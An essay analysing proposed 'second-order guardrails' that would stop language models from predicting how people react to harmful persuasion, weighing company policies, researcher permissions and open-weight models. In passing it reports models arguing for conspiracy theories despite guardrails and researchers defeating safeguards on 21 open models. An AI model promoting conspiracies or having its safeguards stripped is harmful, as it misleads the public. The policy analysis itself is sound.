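AI companies already train their models to refuse to write anti-vaccine propaganda. In their 2024 working paper, Hewitt and colleagues proposed that companies also stop the models from simulating how people would respond to it. They called this a second-order guardrail, unlike the first-order guardrails that stop a model from writing harmful content. Companies would block simulated experiments in which the treatment is socially harmful, but grant permission for legitimate work, such as research on antisocial topics and content moderation.

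### Checking the question instead of the answer

A first-order guardrail can work by checking the model's reply, but a second-order guardrail has to rely on the prompt, because the reply is only a number. A single prompt may look like an ordinary survey question. The experiment becomes obvious only when the same account sends the same post hundreds of times with different demographic profiles, so a company would have to look at patterns of use as well as single requests.

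First-order guardrails can be effective, though they vary between models. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Several leading models argued for the theories despite their standard guardrails, and substantially increased belief in them. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, almost entirely refused. Telling a model to give only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. That instruction wouldn't prevent the misuse that worried Hewitt and colleagues, because a forecast that a frightening article will lower vaccination intentions by 3 points can be accurate.

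The proposal includes special permissions because people who work against harmful messages could use the same forecasts. Moderators can't review everything, so they need to know which posts do the most damage. Scientific American's *AI Tool Predicts Whether Online Health Misinformation Will Cause Real-World Harm* describes another way of trying to identify them. Eugenia Rho, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, and her colleagues trained a language model to identify the gist, or underlying meaning, of nearly 80,000 Reddit posts from 2020 and 2021. They were especially interested in posts that implied a causal link, such as one by a user who had felt terrible ever since a Pfizer shot. When these causal gists grew stronger, COVID hospitalizations and deaths rose nationwide.

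Rho's team hopes platforms and health officials will use the method to moderate content. But a wave of illness gives people more to post about, and Rebecca Weldon, a psychologist who was not involved, suggested that the posts and the outcomes may reinforce each other. Randomized experiments avoid this problem, so a model that can predict their results might be a better guide for moderators.

### Notice to the companies and a public demo

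Ashokkumar and colleagues notified OpenAI and Anthropic of their findings three months before publication. Security researchers similarly tell a software company about a flaw privately, and often give it 90 days to fix the flaw before they publish. But a software company can usually fix a flaw without removing anything its customers want. A model's ability to predict readers' responses probably comes from the same general knowledge that makes it useful for other tasks, so a company would find it easier to restrict how people use that ability than to remove it. Neither company is known to have replied publicly.

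The page for the authors' public demo, Stanford's *Experimental Results Forecaster*, lists no restrictions on the messages people may test. The demo may still block some messages without notice, and it is subject to OpenAI's rules because it runs on one of the company's models.

It seems inconsistent to offer the public a tool while asking companies to restrict what it can do. The demo probably adds little risk, since anyone with access to a language model could write similar prompts. But a ready-made website helps people who wouldn't go to that trouble, and they are the people a guardrail is most likely to stop. A demo with a published second-order guardrail would have been a useful test of the proposal.

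### What current rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic have no explicit rule against predicting how harmful messages will affect people, but both ban some purposes that such predictions could serve.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using its services to manipulate or deceive people, to campaign politically or to interfere in elections. The ban covers any use for these purposes, so ranking anti-vaccine posts in order to deceive people would arguably break it, even if the model wrote none of the posts. None of the changes in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) concerns persuasion.

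The closest thing to a second-order rule is in OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*. Its examples bar campaigns from using OpenAI's models to assess which voter or audience should receive which message, but allow them to brainstorm slogans and analyze data. The examples don't mention predicting which slogan would work best overall. The explicit ban therefore covers targeting, which GPT-4 did fairly poorly, but not choosing the strongest message overall, which it did better. The ban also applies only to messages about candidates, parties and ballot measures, so it doesn't cover most anti-vaccine campaigns.

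Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits creating or spreading false or misleading medical information. Ranking existing posts does neither, but Anthropic also prohibits contributing to tools or systems designed for deceptive campaigns. That rule might cover a system that ranks posts for such a campaign.

Most of Anthropic's examples of deceptive campaigns involve disguise, such as fake accounts, hidden sponsors and networks of supposedly independent websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) similarly defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion by people who hide their identity or intentions. An activist who shares alarming but accurate news stories under their own name doesn't fit either description.

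Companies also have frameworks for severe risks, which set out how they will test and protect their most capable models. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, but stopped in April 2025 and left it to other measures, such as usage policies and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behavior over the course of their interactions with the model. A model that only ranks posts never interacts with their readers, so it would seem to fall outside this threshold.

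The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a broader definition. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which includes distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. Helping a propagandist choose posts could count, although the code doesn't single out prediction or prescribe a second-order guardrail. The code is voluntary, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out, though OpenAI has signed it and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter probably wouldn't cover small models trained specifically to predict experiments, like those of Kolluri and colleagues.

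### Moderators and propagandists want the same ranking

A moderator deciding which of 90 posts to deal with first and a propagandist deciding which to spread could give a model the same posts and ask the same question. A guardrail that checks only the prompt would then have to block both or neither.

A company can, however, look at what else a user does. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, so it can already refuse to help plan propaganda as well as write it, at least when the purpose is clear. The same user had asked for help editing status reports on other covert operations. In OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), the banned accounts had generated comments and political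 cartoons, edited work reports and sought help designing systems to monitor social media. Such requests give investigators far more evidence than a list of posts and a survey question.

Even a good detector would mostly flag innocent people if propagandists were rare among the users who simulate responses to harmful texts. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of these users is a propagandist, and the detector flags 90% of propagandists and 5% of everyone else (all three numbers are invented). Among 100,000 users, it would flag 90 of the 100 propagandists and 4,995 of the other 99,900 users. About 98% of the flagged users would be innocent.

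Special permissions would reduce this problem. Moderators and researchers could identify themselves in advance, so the company wouldn't have to guess their intentions. But everyone else with a legitimate reason would have to apply or go without.

### Harmful messages can be accurate

Deciding which messages a second-order guardrail should cover requires more than fact-checking. Accurate news stories caused some of the harm in Allen and colleagues' study of Facebook, and a guardrail limited to false claims would miss them. But a guardrail that also covered accurate reporting could stop a newspaper editor from checking whether a headline about a death after vaccination would mislead readers.

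Hewitt and colleagues' criterion is social harm, which can cover accurate messages, but someone has to decide what is harmful. Even for vaccines, that judgment can change. In April 2021, British health authorities advised offering adults under 30 an alternative to the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots. A message that discouraged 25-year-olds from getting that vaccine might have looked harmful in March and consistent with official advice a month later. On immigration or abortion, people disagree about which changes of opinion would be harmful.

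Bickley suggests that safeguards may need to cover the use of AI to rank, optimize or target harmful persuasion. These safeguards would apply regardless of how the model's output was produced, whereas the proposal by Ashokkumar and colleagues concerns simulated experiments. Both proposals depend on a definition of harm.

Anthropic has already had to narrow an overly broad ban on all types of lobbying and campaign content, after users complained that it also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. According to its *Usage Policy Update*, the company replaced the ban with restrictions on deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter and campaign targeting.

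A second-order guardrail could likewise start with a short list of messages that most people agree are harmful, such as those that encourage violence or give voters the wrong election date. It would miss a lot of harmful persuasion, including many of the accurate stories about vaccines, but it would block fewer legitimate studies.

### Who would get permission

OpenAI and Anthropic already make exceptions to some of their restrictions. OpenAI grants them to specific partners case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Anthropic lets people working in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programs. A program for research on harmful persuasion could work similarly, but neither company mentions one in its policy.

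Vetting may be harder for this kind of work than for biology. A biologist who works with dangerous organisms usually has a laboratory and an employer with safety rules. Someone studying rumors could be a graduate student, a fact-checker at a small newspaper or a volunteer who moderates a forum. If companies accepted only universities and large platforms, they would exclude many of these people. If they accepted anyone with a plausible project description, they might approve a consultant who works for a health charity one month and a tobacco company the next. Limiting each approval to a specific project, as OpenAI does with its exceptions, would reduce that risk but add paperwork for everyone.

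Government work raises a separate problem because Anthropic prohibits using its models to identify content to censor on behalf of a government organization. A health department could presumably use a model to rank rumors when deciding which to answer publicly, but not when deciding which to have removed. A permission for "content moderation" would need to distinguish these uses, even though the ranking is the same.

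Companies would also gain more control over research into their own products. OpenAI already lists "unsolicited safety testing" among prohibited uses, so outsiders who wanted to repeat the anti-vaccine test on a newer model might need the company's approval. An independent body could vet researchers instead. University ethics boards are an obvious candidate, but they mainly review studies with human participants and would have to start reviewing simulations, which have none. Moderators and journalists would still need somewhere else to apply.

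### Models outside the companies' control

A guardrail at OpenAI or Anthropic has no effect on open-weight models that people run on their own computers, and the *Nature* paper found that these models also predict experiments well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

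Three months is a short delay, and even that may overstate the protection, because a propagandist doesn't need the latest model. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the danger with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Developers can train open-weight models to refuse certain requests, but the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular models they tested.

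This is a serious weakness in the proposal, because a determined, well-funded group could use an open-weight model. A second-order guardrail could still be worthwhile, because many people will use whichever chatbot they already have and give up if it refuses. It would be more likely to stop a lone activist than a government agency with technical staff, and it would burden researchers and moderators who follow the rules.

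Propagandists can also test messages on real people, by paying survey participants or by comparing two versions of an advertisement. If they would do this without the model, restricting it would only make their testing slower and more expensive. But a large survey experiment may be too expensive for small operations, and survey companies can refuse the work. Advertising tests are cheaper, but they often measure clicks, and people may click on an advertisement without changing their minds.
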